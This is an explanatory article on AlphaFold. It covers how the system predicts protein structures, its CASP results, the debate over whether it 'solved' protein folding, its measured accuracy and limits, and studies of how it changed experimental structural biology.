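# How much AlphaFold has accelerated biology, as structural biologists judge it

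## What AlphaFold predicts and how biologists came to use it

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence system, made by Google DeepMind, that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy in a blind test in 2020, and two of its creators won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins and how those shapes make them work, agree that it was a large advance but disagree about whether it "solved" protein folding, how much it has sped up research, and what it has done for drug design.

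### Protein structures and what they cost

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds, and the resulting arrangement of its atoms is the protein's structure. Structure largely determines what a protein does, because proteins work by touching other molecules, and their shapes have to fit together. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to replicate. Structural biologists first reported the enzyme's structure in 1989. Other researchers then designed molecules to fit into its binding site and block it, and US regulators approved the first such drug, saquinavir, in 1995. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) use this example in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* to explain why biologists want structures.

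A protein's structure is much harder to determine than its sequence, the order of its amino acids, which can be read from DNA. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered pattern. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they freeze many copies of the protein and combine images of them, using instruments that cost millions of dollars. Hill and Stein estimate that a single structure takes months to years of work and costs around $100,000 or more. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives an older figure of about $70,000, even with high-throughput methods. Both figures are rough because some proteins are much harder to work with than others. The median time between collecting the data and depositing the finished structure is 11 months, which excludes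 the time needed to make and crystallize the protein.

Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to the 2022 review *Protein Data Bank*. The archive now holds about 130,000 distinct protein structures. Sequence databases list hundreds of millions of proteins, so researchers have determined the structures of less than 0.1 per cent of them by experiment.

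Structure prediction is appealing because it computes the structure from the sequence without an experiment. People often call this "the protein folding problem", although strictly, folding is the physical process by which the chain takes its shape. Trying every possible shape would take far too long. Hill and Stein quote an estimate that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible conformations. At 10^13 conformations per second, trying them all would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

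### The CASP test

By the early 1990s several groups had reported good predictions, but some of them may have already known the structures they were predicting. To prevent this, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others organised a blind test in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), and they have repeated it every two years since (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*).

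Laboratories that have just solved a structure, or are about to, keep it private and give the organisers the sequence. Competing groups usually have three weeks to send in their models. Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, compare the models with the experimental structures. In the 2020 round, CASP14, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' paper, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). The organisers split some proteins into domains, parts that fold more or less independently, and scored each part separately, so the number of "targets" varies a little from one account of CASP14 to the next.

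The main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the experimental structure as closely as it can. It then measures how far each amino acid's central backbone atom is from its true position, meaning its position in the experimental structure. GDT_TS is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms (Å):

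GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

An angstrom (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. Suppose a model places 70 per cent of its amino acids within 1 Å, 88 per cent within 2 Å, 97 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Its score is (70 + 88 + 97 + 100) / 4 = 88.75. An amino acid within 1 Å counts towards all four percentages, and one that is 6 Å out still counts towards the last, so one badly placed loop does not ruin a good model's score. A model can therefore score in the high eighties with 30 per cent of its backbone more than 1 Å out of place.

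As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues treat a score of 20 as random, 50 as the right overall fold and 70 as an accurate fold both locally and globally. Above 80, the details start to be correct. There is less agreement on what score equals an experiment. CASP's organisers use about 90, because experimental structures also contain errors and because the trend of the best scores in earlier rounds levelled off near 90 even for the easiest proteins. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors of CASP14, use 95, though they also describe a score of 92.4 as within the range of experimental structures.

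For years hardly anyone came close to either number, and progress largely stalled between the 2002 and 2016 rounds. In 2018 several groups adopted deep learning, and the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. The first AlphaFold won that round, producing the best model for about a third of the targets.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The system that won in 2020 was a completely different model from the 2018 one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2021) describes the 2020 system's method.

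The program takes an amino acid sequence and searches databases of more than two billion others for its evolutionary relatives. It lines these up in a table, the multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one mutates into a bulkier one, the protein may keep working only if the other changes too. So when two columns change together across many organisms, the two positions are probably in contact. Biologists had been trying for decades to use this pattern. AlphaFold can also use a related structure from the PDB, but does not need one.

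The network keeps a second table alongside the alignment, called the pairwise representation, with one cell for every pair of amino acids. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that is 300 × 300 cells, each with a list of numbers about the pair's relative position.

Both tables pass through 48 blocks of a network that Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. In every block, patterns in the alignment update the cells of the pair table, and the pair table then changes how much weight the network gives to different parts of the alignment. Earlier work had transferred information from the alignment to the pairs only once. If A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network also uses two sides of each such triangle to adjust the third. Without this step, the pair table could easily end up with a set of distances that no real object could have.

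The structure module turns all this into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle, and starts with every triangle at the same point, facing the same way. Over repeated rounds, it uses the pair table to move and turn the triangles into place. It also works out the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone. For most of this process, the triangles do not have to join into a chain, so the network can repair one region without moving the rest. A short physics calculation at the end removes impossible bonds and overlapping atoms, but does not make the model more accurate.

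The network then feeds its output back in as input and runs again, a step called recycling. Each prediction takes four passes through 48 blocks, or 192 blocks in all. Jumper and colleagues read out an intermediate structure after every block to see how a prediction forms. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein of the Covid-19 virus, it kept rearranging pieces until nearly the end.

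The last output is pLDDT, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, which estimates how well the prediction would match an experiment. Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, advise users to trust fine detail above 90 and the path of the backbone between 70 and 90, and to be careful between 50 and 70. Below 50, the predicted chain often looks like loose spaghetti, and that stretch of the real protein probably has no fixed shape. Jumper and colleagues tested the score on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy. The score is therefore a useful guide, but some confident predictions will be wrong.

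Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on PDB structures released up to April 2018, so it depends on decades of the same experiments it was supposed to spare people from doing. To get more training data, they used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the PDB structures together.

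AlphaFold 2's dependence on related sequences is also a weakness, because accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Going beyond 100 or so adds little. When the team reran the CASP14 proteins without two large databases that include sequences from soil, seawater and other environments, the average score fell by 6.1 points, mostly because the scores for a few proteins dropped by 20 or more. AlphaFold 2 also does much worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different proteins. It is fast, taking about a minute on one graphics processor for a chain of 384 amino acids, plus the time for the database search.

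### The result in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS at CASP14 was 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports scores above 70 on 87 of 92 domains and above 90 on 58. The assessors rank groups by adding up how far each one scores above the field on each target. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the next group's was 90.8.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built his own structure prediction network, counted AlphaFold 2's model as the best on 88 of 97 targets. Other groups did not beat it on all of the remaining nine. AlQuraishi lists only 93 predictions from AlphaFold, so it seems to have had no entry for about four targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found just four on which another group scored higher. After the 2018 round, he had not expected scores above 90 on most targets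 until the late 2020s.

AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on the hardest proteins, where it usually scored above 80 and the second-best model below 60. That is the difference between getting most details right and getting only the general fold right. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures somewhat understate the error because the measure excludes the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein.

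The results were so good that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked during the round that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues could test this with X-ray data from a protein in a microbe's membrane. They had tried for almost a decade to turn the data into a structure, and no one had a solved structure that the group could have looked up. They solved it readily once they used AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point.

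A few of the entries, however, had human help. For ORF8, DeepMind's researchers searched extra databases for more related sequences and tried several variants of the network. They later changed the system to reach about the same accuracy without intervention, which was necessary for running it on millions of proteins.

### The database and its users

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021. Most biologists never needed to run it, because that month DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) also opened the AlphaFold Database, a free website of ready-made predictions. The first release had about 365,000 structures, including almost all human proteins. A release in December 2021 added about 560,000 more, covering most of Swiss-Prot, a hand-curated list of proteins that biologists know to be important. In July 2022 the total passed 200 million.

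That last release covered nearly every known protein. Hill and Stein describe it as covering all of them, but Varadi and colleagues list exclusions, including viral proteins and most chains longer than 1,280 amino acids. By September 2026 the database held over 260 million predictions, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, and anyone may use the data, including companies. The database has also begun to cover complexes, in which two or more proteins bind together. It added 1.7 million of them in March 2026, according to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*, and several thousand viral ones in September. It is no longer the largest collection of predicted structures. In May 2026 the Biohub institute in San Francisco published an atlas of 1.1 billion, though one scientist interviewed in Callaway and Naddaf's *New protein-folding AI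 vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (2026) sees it as a supplement to AlphaFold's database, not a replacement.

Published counts of the database's users differ. In November 2025, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaFold* over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries, with over 1 million users in low- and middle-income countries. That same month, Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) reported 4,501,953 total users of the website in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*. Four months later, EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* gave a figure of over 3.4 million. A running total cannot shrink, so these figures must count different things, and not every visitor to a website is a researcher. They do show that the audience goes far beyond structural biology. Bulk downloads may be a better measure of heavy use. People have downloaded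 the database's bulk files, each with all the predictions for one organism, more than 18,000 times.

In October 2024, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. Earlier that year DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team, as Scientific American reported in August 2026 in *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, but the database and the prediction server are still running.

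## Whether AlphaFold solved protein folding

In his closing remarks at the CASP14 meeting in December 2020, John Moult said that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the protein folding problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024). The organisers meant only that it could predict the structures of single protein chains. Mohammed AlQuraishi agreed with them and thought that most people at the meeting did too. He noticed more mixed reactions on Twitter among scientists who worked further from structure prediction.

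### What AlQuraishi meant by "solved"

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, his essay about the meeting, AlQuraishi pointed out that people use "protein folding" as a name for several different problems. He listed five:

- predicting the structure of a single domain
- predicting the structure of a whole chain, which may have several domains
- predicting the structure of a complex of several chains
- predicting a protein's major conformations, the different shapes it takes as it works
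- predicting the pathway by which the chain folds

He credited AlphaFold 2 with solving the whole-chain problem for chains that hold their shape without a partner protein or a cofactor, such as a metal ion, when it had related sequences to work from. In such cases, it could predict a chain's lowest-energy structure to within 3 to 4 Å more than 90 per cent of the time.

This is a much looser standard than matching an experiment, and the CASP14 predictions met it comfortably. Half of them had a backbone error under 1.6 Å, and three-quarters were under 2.5 Å. Unlike DeepMind's median of 0.96 Å, these figures include the worst-fitting parts. With side chains included, half were under 2.1 Å and three-quarters were under 3 Å. Only five predictions had a GDT_TS below 70, and AlQuraishi doubted that all five were real failures. Two of the proteins had experimental structures from nuclear magnetic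 resonance (NMR), which can reflect floppy proteins with no well-defined shape. The other three were parts of complexes, but AlphaFold 2 had modelled them as lone chains.

AlQuraishi then argued that most of what remained was engineering. He defines an engineering problem as one where experts know what has to be done, even if the work is enormous, and a scientific problem as one where nobody knows the route, so it could take a year or a century. As part of the argument, he said he had not expected this accuracy until the late 2020s and had thought it might be impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms. Now that AlphaFold 2 had shown that a solution existed, he considered complexes an engineering problem, and "possibly" major conformations as well. He predicted that moving from single chains to complexes would be easier than predicting single chains accurately had been. The only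 remaining problem he still considered scientific was the folding pathway.

He admitted the argument was partly about words, and half wished nobody had said "solution". But he wrote that if a solution had to cover every odd case, biologists could never use the word.

### Objections and replies

Some prominent structural biologists rejected the claim that AlphaFold had solved protein folding. Moore, Hendrickson, Henderson and Brunger titled their 2022 article in *Science* "The protein-folding problem: not yet solved" (cited in Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*).

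If "folding" means the physical process, the critics are right, because AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how a real chain reaches it. The network's intermediate structures are only steps in a calculation. AlQuraishi did not dispute this, and called the folding process "a completely different problem" that might take 5 years or 100 to solve.

AlphaFold 2 also depends on related sequences, whereas a protein in a cell folds without any information about its evolutionary relatives. AlQuraishi, who had worked for over a decade on predicting structures from a single sequence, conceded that AlphaFold 2 had not done this. He compared the remaining task to finding a second proof of a theorem, which interests mainly specialists. That is a fair answer for a biologist who just wants a structure and whose protein has many relatives, but it is little help to one studying fast-changing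 viral proteins or antibodies. According to *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*, AlphaFold 3 replaced AlphaFold 2's Evoformer with a module that does not rely on joint changes between related sequences, so the objection applies somewhat less to AlphaFold 3.

A related worry was that a network trained on known structures would fail on unfamiliar ones. CASP14, held in 2020, was a good test of this because the organisers look for proteins that differ from known structures. By their measure, that year's set was harder than those of the previous few rounds.

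The objection about static shapes is more serious. Biologists now know that many proteins have several working shapes, whereas the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, whose work gave the folding problem its classic form, assumed that each sequence has one. AlQuraishi replied that a crystal structure is also a single shape, which the protein takes when forced into a crystal, under conditions nothing like those inside a cell. But this only shows that crystallography has the same weakness, which experimenters can often get around by determining the structure again in another state.

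Terwilliger and colleagues add that AlphaFold 2 ignores ligands, chemical modifications and the protein's surroundings, so it cannot be expected to correctly predict the details that depend on them. DeepMind's later versions handle partner proteins and many ligands, with mixed success.

Some people on Twitter said they would be interested when the error in AlphaFold's predictions fell to 0.2 Å. AlQuraishi thought this standard was too strict for many biological questions, which need accuracy of only 3 or 4 Å, though he made an exception for drug discovery.

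### How accurate the predictions are

Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 against X-ray data from 102 recent crystal structures. They computed a map of each protein's electron density without using the published model, so the map could not be biased towards it. They then checked both the published model and AlphaFold's prediction against the map. To find out how much difference is normal, they also compared 926 pairs of structures in which the same protein had crystallized in two different ways.

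| | Median error | Amino acids more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About one in ten of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with the most confidence was more than 2 Å from its position in the published structure, twice the rate between two crystals of the same protein. Some of these errors are less serious than others because the researchers aligned each whole prediction with the whole structure. If AlphaFold predicted two domains correctly but set them at a slightly wrong angle, many well-modelled amino acids would count as misplaced. The pLDDT score estimates only local accuracy, so it can be high even when the angle is wrong.

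Differences in the backbone do not explain the errors in the side chains, because the researchers attached each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone before checking it. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 per cent of side chains differed from the published model, and 7 per cent of all the side chains clearly contradicted the X-ray data. The figures for pairs of crystals were 6 and 2 per cent. The errors also affected amino acids important enough to be discussed in the papers describing these structures. Those papers mentioned 733 amino acids by name, and AlphaFold got 53 of them (7 per cent) clearly wrong.

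Where AlphaFold's predictions differed from the published structures in this sample, the published structures fitted the data much better, although some scientists had suggested that the predictions might be more accurate. AlphaFold probably did better on this sample than it would on a wider range of proteins, since 86 per cent of the sample's amino acids had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36 per cent across all human proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, likewise call AlphaFold's effect transformative but argue that biology still needs experimental structures.

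CASP's organisers reached a more favourable verdict after CASP16, the 2024 round. The best predictions of single chains had improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all since. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because, for most proteins, the models already agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows.

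The organisers' result seems to contradict that of Terwilliger and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. The organisers took the best model that any group submitted for each protein, while Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 alone. GDT_TS also barely distinguishes a typical error of 0.3 Å from one of 0.6 Å, because its finest threshold is 1 Å. Both sets of results support AlQuraishi's claim about single chains at 3 to 4 Å, but the X-ray comparison is evidence against the stronger claim that a prediction is as good as an experiment.

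Large proteins are still harder to predict accurately. In CASP16, even the best model scored below 90 on 21 of the protein parts the assessors scored, and only three of these came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids. Predictions for membrane proteins, which are hard to study in the laboratory, were no worse than for other proteins, though the last three CASP rounds included only 15 parts from membrane proteins.

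### Complexes

AlQuraishi's claim about engineering held up very well at first. DeepMind retrained an architecture similar to AlphaFold 2's on complexes and released it as AlphaFold-Multimer. In CASP14, at least one group produced a successful model for 31 per cent of the complexes. In CASP15, two years later in 2022, the figure was 90 per cent, or 37 out of 41 (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*). The threshold for success was fairly low (above 0.5 on each of four scores that run from 0 to 1), but this was still a large improvement, and it came from adapting a known method.

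Progress then slowed. Zhang and colleagues, who assessed the 40 complexes in CASP16, call predicting complexes "an unsolved challenge". Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. To compare the two rounds, the assessors matched complexes of similar difficulty and used DockQ, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the predicted contact between proteins fits the real one. The average for the best models rose from 0.67 to 0.72, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though a second statistical test suggested some real progress.

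The failures included a 27-chain assembly from the human immune system, whose overall arrangement no group got right, and a bacterial enzyme made of six copies of one protein around a large empty space. AlphaFold tends to predict compact structures, and most groups' models missed the space. But the experimenters who supplied the proteins report in *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* that several predicted complexes were accurate enough to interpret biologically.

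Most of the top groups ran AlphaFold many times with varied inputs and then tried to pick out the best result. Even the group that was best at picking identified its own best model for only about 60 per cent of the complexes. Zhang and colleagues worry that CASP is becoming a competition of scale instead of new methods. Relying on scale is more or less what AlQuraishi meant by engineering, but by 2024 it was bringing only modest gains.

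Antibodies are the hardest case for his argument. An antibody and the molecule it attacks have not evolved together, so related sequences can't be used to work out where they touch. On the eight complexes of this kind in CASP16, a public version of AlphaFold 2 had an average DockQ of 0.05. The best group succeeded on more than 60 per cent by using an older, physics-based method to try many ways of fitting the two proteins together, and AlphaFold to refine the results. Eight complexes are too few to show a breakthrough. But if the best approach relied on another method for the initial fitting, it is hard to say that experts already knew what a solution would require.

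CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) describes the 2024 results as suggesting "a performance plateau". For CASP17, the organisers therefore chose areas where deep learning had not yet produced good results, with a separate category for antibodies and other immune complexes. The results meeting opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best model, much as the leading groups did in 2024. The rankings do not show how close the team's models came to experimental structures, so they do not settle whether the plateau has ended.

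### Proteins with more than one shape

Predictions of multiple conformations are much worse. CASP16 had ten targets with distinct alternative shapes, some of which included DNA or RNA. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but groups predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one. Even for that target, the Protein Data Bank already held structures of distantly related proteins in a similar state. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the state of the art "is still very poor".

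One failure was on the spike protein of an arenavirus, which has an open and a closed form. Groups knew they had to predict both, yet most of their models for either form looked like the open one. The organisers also set a test on a flexible six-amino-acid link that joins two domains and takes a range of shapes. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data. The groups that did best on alternative shapes usually ran AlphaFold 2 many times with improved alignments and then selected among the models, according to *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*.

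AlQuraishi was right to write "possibly." One explanation for the poor results is a lack of data, since the archive holds far more examples of single chains than of anything else CASP tests. If that were the only obstacle, this would be an engineering problem, though an expensive one. But researchers still disagree about whether networks can find new conformations or succeed only when their training data included all the relevant shapes. Until that is settled, predicting conformations looks more like what AlQuraishi called a scientific problem.

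### The end of DeepMind's AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026, news that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team again raised the question of whether protein folding was solved. John Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. Other members had left, moved to other projects at Google or joined Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug discovery company. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier.

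The decision did not surprise Moult. He thought DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could show clearly whether it had succeeded, and then "they did it". Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the ideas behind AlphaFold, said she would have done exactly the same, asking, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

Moult has not extended his 2020 verdict to the rest of structural biology. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them, and he said that "a whole string of these problems" are not fully solved. He doubted that the break-up would slow progress, because other groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold and are continuing the work.

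## How far AlphaFold sped up experiments and basic research

In 2025, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold's 200 million predictions had achieved what "would take hundreds of millions of years to solve experimentally". They seem to have multiplied the number of predictions by a year or more of laboratory work for each. But that time was saved only if someone would otherwise have done the work, and nobody was planning to determine 200 million structures in the laboratory. How much AlphaFold sped up research depends on what biologists did differently once they had the predictions.

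In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, from December 2020, Mohammed AlQuraishi predicted that X-ray crystallography would benefit at first, because AlphaFold's predictions would help crystallographers interpret their data. He thought models like AlphaFold would begin to undercut crystallography after three to five years, because many biologists who relied on it had few alternatives and could manage with less precise structures. He expected it to survive mainly for work that needs very fine detail, such as drug discovery. He thought cryo-EM had better prospects because its users were turning to large complexes, where they often struggle with the details of the single chains, which AlphaFold predicts well.

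Experimentalists mostly saw AlphaFold as a help to their work, not a replacement for it. By 2023, Read and colleagues had heard of grant and paper reviewers who believed that AlphaFold had made experimental structural biology redundant. Read and colleagues disagreed, and pointed out that the great improvement in cryo-EM in the 2010s had not made crystallography redundant. Experiments also reveal things that nobody thought to look for, such as a metal ion that a protein needs. Terwilliger and colleagues took the same view, calling predictions hypotheses. Similarly, *AlphaFold two years on*, by DeepMind's Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), lists speeding up experimental structure determination among AlphaFold's main uses.

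### How a prediction helps an experiment

In X-ray crystallography, the detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle. Researchers need both to work out where the atoms are. They usually estimate the missing phases by molecular replacement, which starts from the known structure of a similar protein. A program finds a position and orientation in the crystal where that structure would produce roughly the measured pattern. The researchers then calculate phases from the positioned structure and combine them with the measured strengths to make a first map of the protein's electrons. The map shows where the structure is wrong, so they correct it and repeat the calculation until the structure fits the data.

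Crystallographers can start from the known structure of a related protein, which as a rule of thumb should share at least 30 per cent of its sequence with the protein they are studying. Before 2021, those with no such relative in the PDB often had to use slower methods. Now they can start from a prediction, and its errors matter less because the experimental data will expose many of them. In cryo-EM, researchers can fit predicted chains into a blurry map of a complex. Read and colleagues' main example is the nuclear pore complex, the large gateway into a cell's nucleus, which researchers modelled by combining predictions with cryo-EM images and other data.

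AlphaFold's predictions help most at the end of a long process, when researchers interpret their data. Before that, researchers must make the protein, purify it and, for crystallography, crystallize it. These steps often fail. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Mohnen and Gans (2026) report that the Protein Structure Initiative, a large US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, got fewer than 3 per cent of its chosen proteins as far as the PDB. Predictions can also help researchers decide which part of a protein to make.

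A prediction can also shorten the search for something to test. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilization, but did not know how it recognises sperm. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024) used AlphaFold-Multimer, the version for protein complexes, to screen each of four known fertilization proteins against about 1,400 proteins from the testis. The screen picked out Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction and no experimental structure. AlphaFold predicted that it forms a complex with two known sperm proteins, Izumo1 and Spaca6.

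The team then confirmed in the laboratory that the three proteins form a complex in cells and that animals are sterile when it fails to form, SciTechDaily reported. Two of the three make up the site where Bouncer binds. Another group's paper, *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*, predicted a five-protein complex between mammalian egg and sperm without experimental confirmation. Its reviewers listed this as a weakness and cited Deneke and colleagues for the missing evidence. AlphaFold saved Pauli's team a great deal of searching, but they still needed experiments to confirm the prediction.

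### Experimental structures since 2021

Hill and Stein tested whether researchers had cut back on determining protein structures by experiment. They counted 61,638 structures deposited in the PDB from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out Covid-19 proteins and counting each batch of near-identical structures once. The rate did not fall after the AlphaFold Database opened in July 2021, and may have risen slightly. Over 60 per cent of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structure work at about the same rate.

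Hill and Stein found little sign that experimenters had kept up their output by moving to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The average AlphaFold confidence score of the proteins experimenters chose fell by only one point, while scores for individual proteins typically differ from the average by more than ten. The economists add that steady output does not prove that all the experiments were still worth doing, since many structural biologists have tenure and may prefer the work they trained for.

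Crystallographers did change how they solved structures, using molecular replacement more often after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein grouped proteins by how closely their sequences matched those of proteins already in the PDB. For proteins with no match, the share solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points from just under half. It rose by 12 points for proteins whose best match was no more than 33 per cent, and by 5 to 7 points for closer matches, where the method was already standard.

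The starting models show that AlphaFold was responsible for much of this. Among molecular-replacement structures that had no close relative in the PDB and reported a starting model, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction by early 2024. For proteins with a close relative, the figure was 10 per cent. So AlphaFold made the last step easier for proteins without one. The figures do not show how much time it saved, and the steady total suggests that other steps, such as making and crystallizing the protein, still limited how quickly structures were solved.

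### Why AlphaFold's users deposit more structures

A study from the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, seems to contradict this. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49 per cent higher rate than other structural biologists did. They identified these researchers by tracing direct and indirect citations of the main AlphaFold 2 papers, and matched them with people who had similar earlier careers.

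Their other results were smaller or mixed. Researchers who used AlphaFold published only 2.5 per cent more papers on average. Since one paper can report several structures, some of the extra structures may have come from the same projects. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as to cite other structural biology papers, but clinical citations of its users' work as a whole did not detectably rise. Patents were 23 to 34 per cent more likely to cite work that built on AlphaFold 2, but other recent advances in structural biology had similar effects.

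DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of its methods and conclusions. Hassabis and colleagues presented the results more favourably than the full findings justify. They quoted the doubling in clinical citations for papers but left out the finding of no increase for researchers.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish cause and effect. People who adopt a new tool early may already be more productive or have more money, and matching on past careers removes only part of the difference. Yu (2026) found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, according to Hill and Stein. Yu (2024) found no increase in the number of papers.

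But even if AlphaFold caused the whole gain, the total number of structures would hardly change, because most structures still come from papers that do not cite it. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, linked 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold 2. Of every 100 structures that year, then, about 20.5 came from users. If AlphaFold had raised their output by 47 per cent, they would have produced this many without it:

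20.5 / 1.47 = 13.9

Without AlphaFold, the total would have been 93.4 instead of 100, so AlphaFold would have raised it by about 7 per cent. That increase is small enough to miss in a total that changes for many other reasons, so both studies can be right. The estimate is rough because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson define users more loosely than Sun and colleagues do, and a larger share of users would mean a larger effect on the total.

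### Whether experimenters turned to new proteins

AlphaFold might also have changed which proteins experimenters study, but the evidence conflicts. Sun and colleagues sorted the PDB's proteins into families whose members share at least 70 per cent of their sequence. They counted a structure as novel if its family had no structure until the year before. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence and in papers that cite AlphaFold.

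Structures from those papers fit their X-ray data slightly less well on average. The difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures with equally sharp data, which suggests that AlphaFold's users were taking on harder proteins rather than doing worse work.

Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each chain AlphaFold predicts confidently. For proteins whose whole chain it predicts confidently, AlphaFold's release raised deposits of structures by 41 per cent and further structures of already solved proteins by 64 per cent. The number of first structures did not increase, and a larger share of them were of proteins similar to solved ones. Structures with new folds or from new families became less common. Much of the growth was in alternative conformations and proteins bound to other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 does not reliably predict.

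The 41 per cent compares well-covered proteins with the rest, so it is not the increase in the total number of structures experimenters produced. Some of it could be work that would otherwise have gone to other proteins. Qian (2026), whose results Hill and Stein summarise, found that within narrow classes of protein, experimenters moved away from proteins with an average pLDDT above 90, especially if few other scientists needed the structures.

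The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Sun and colleagues also count a protein as novel if it shares 60 per cent of its sequence with one whose structure is already solved, while Mohnen and Gans would probably place it close to existing knowledge. These differences do not fully explain why one study found that a decline in new families had stopped and the other found fewer structures from new families. For now, the evidence that AlphaFold helps experimenters ask further questions about known proteins is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to study unknown ones.

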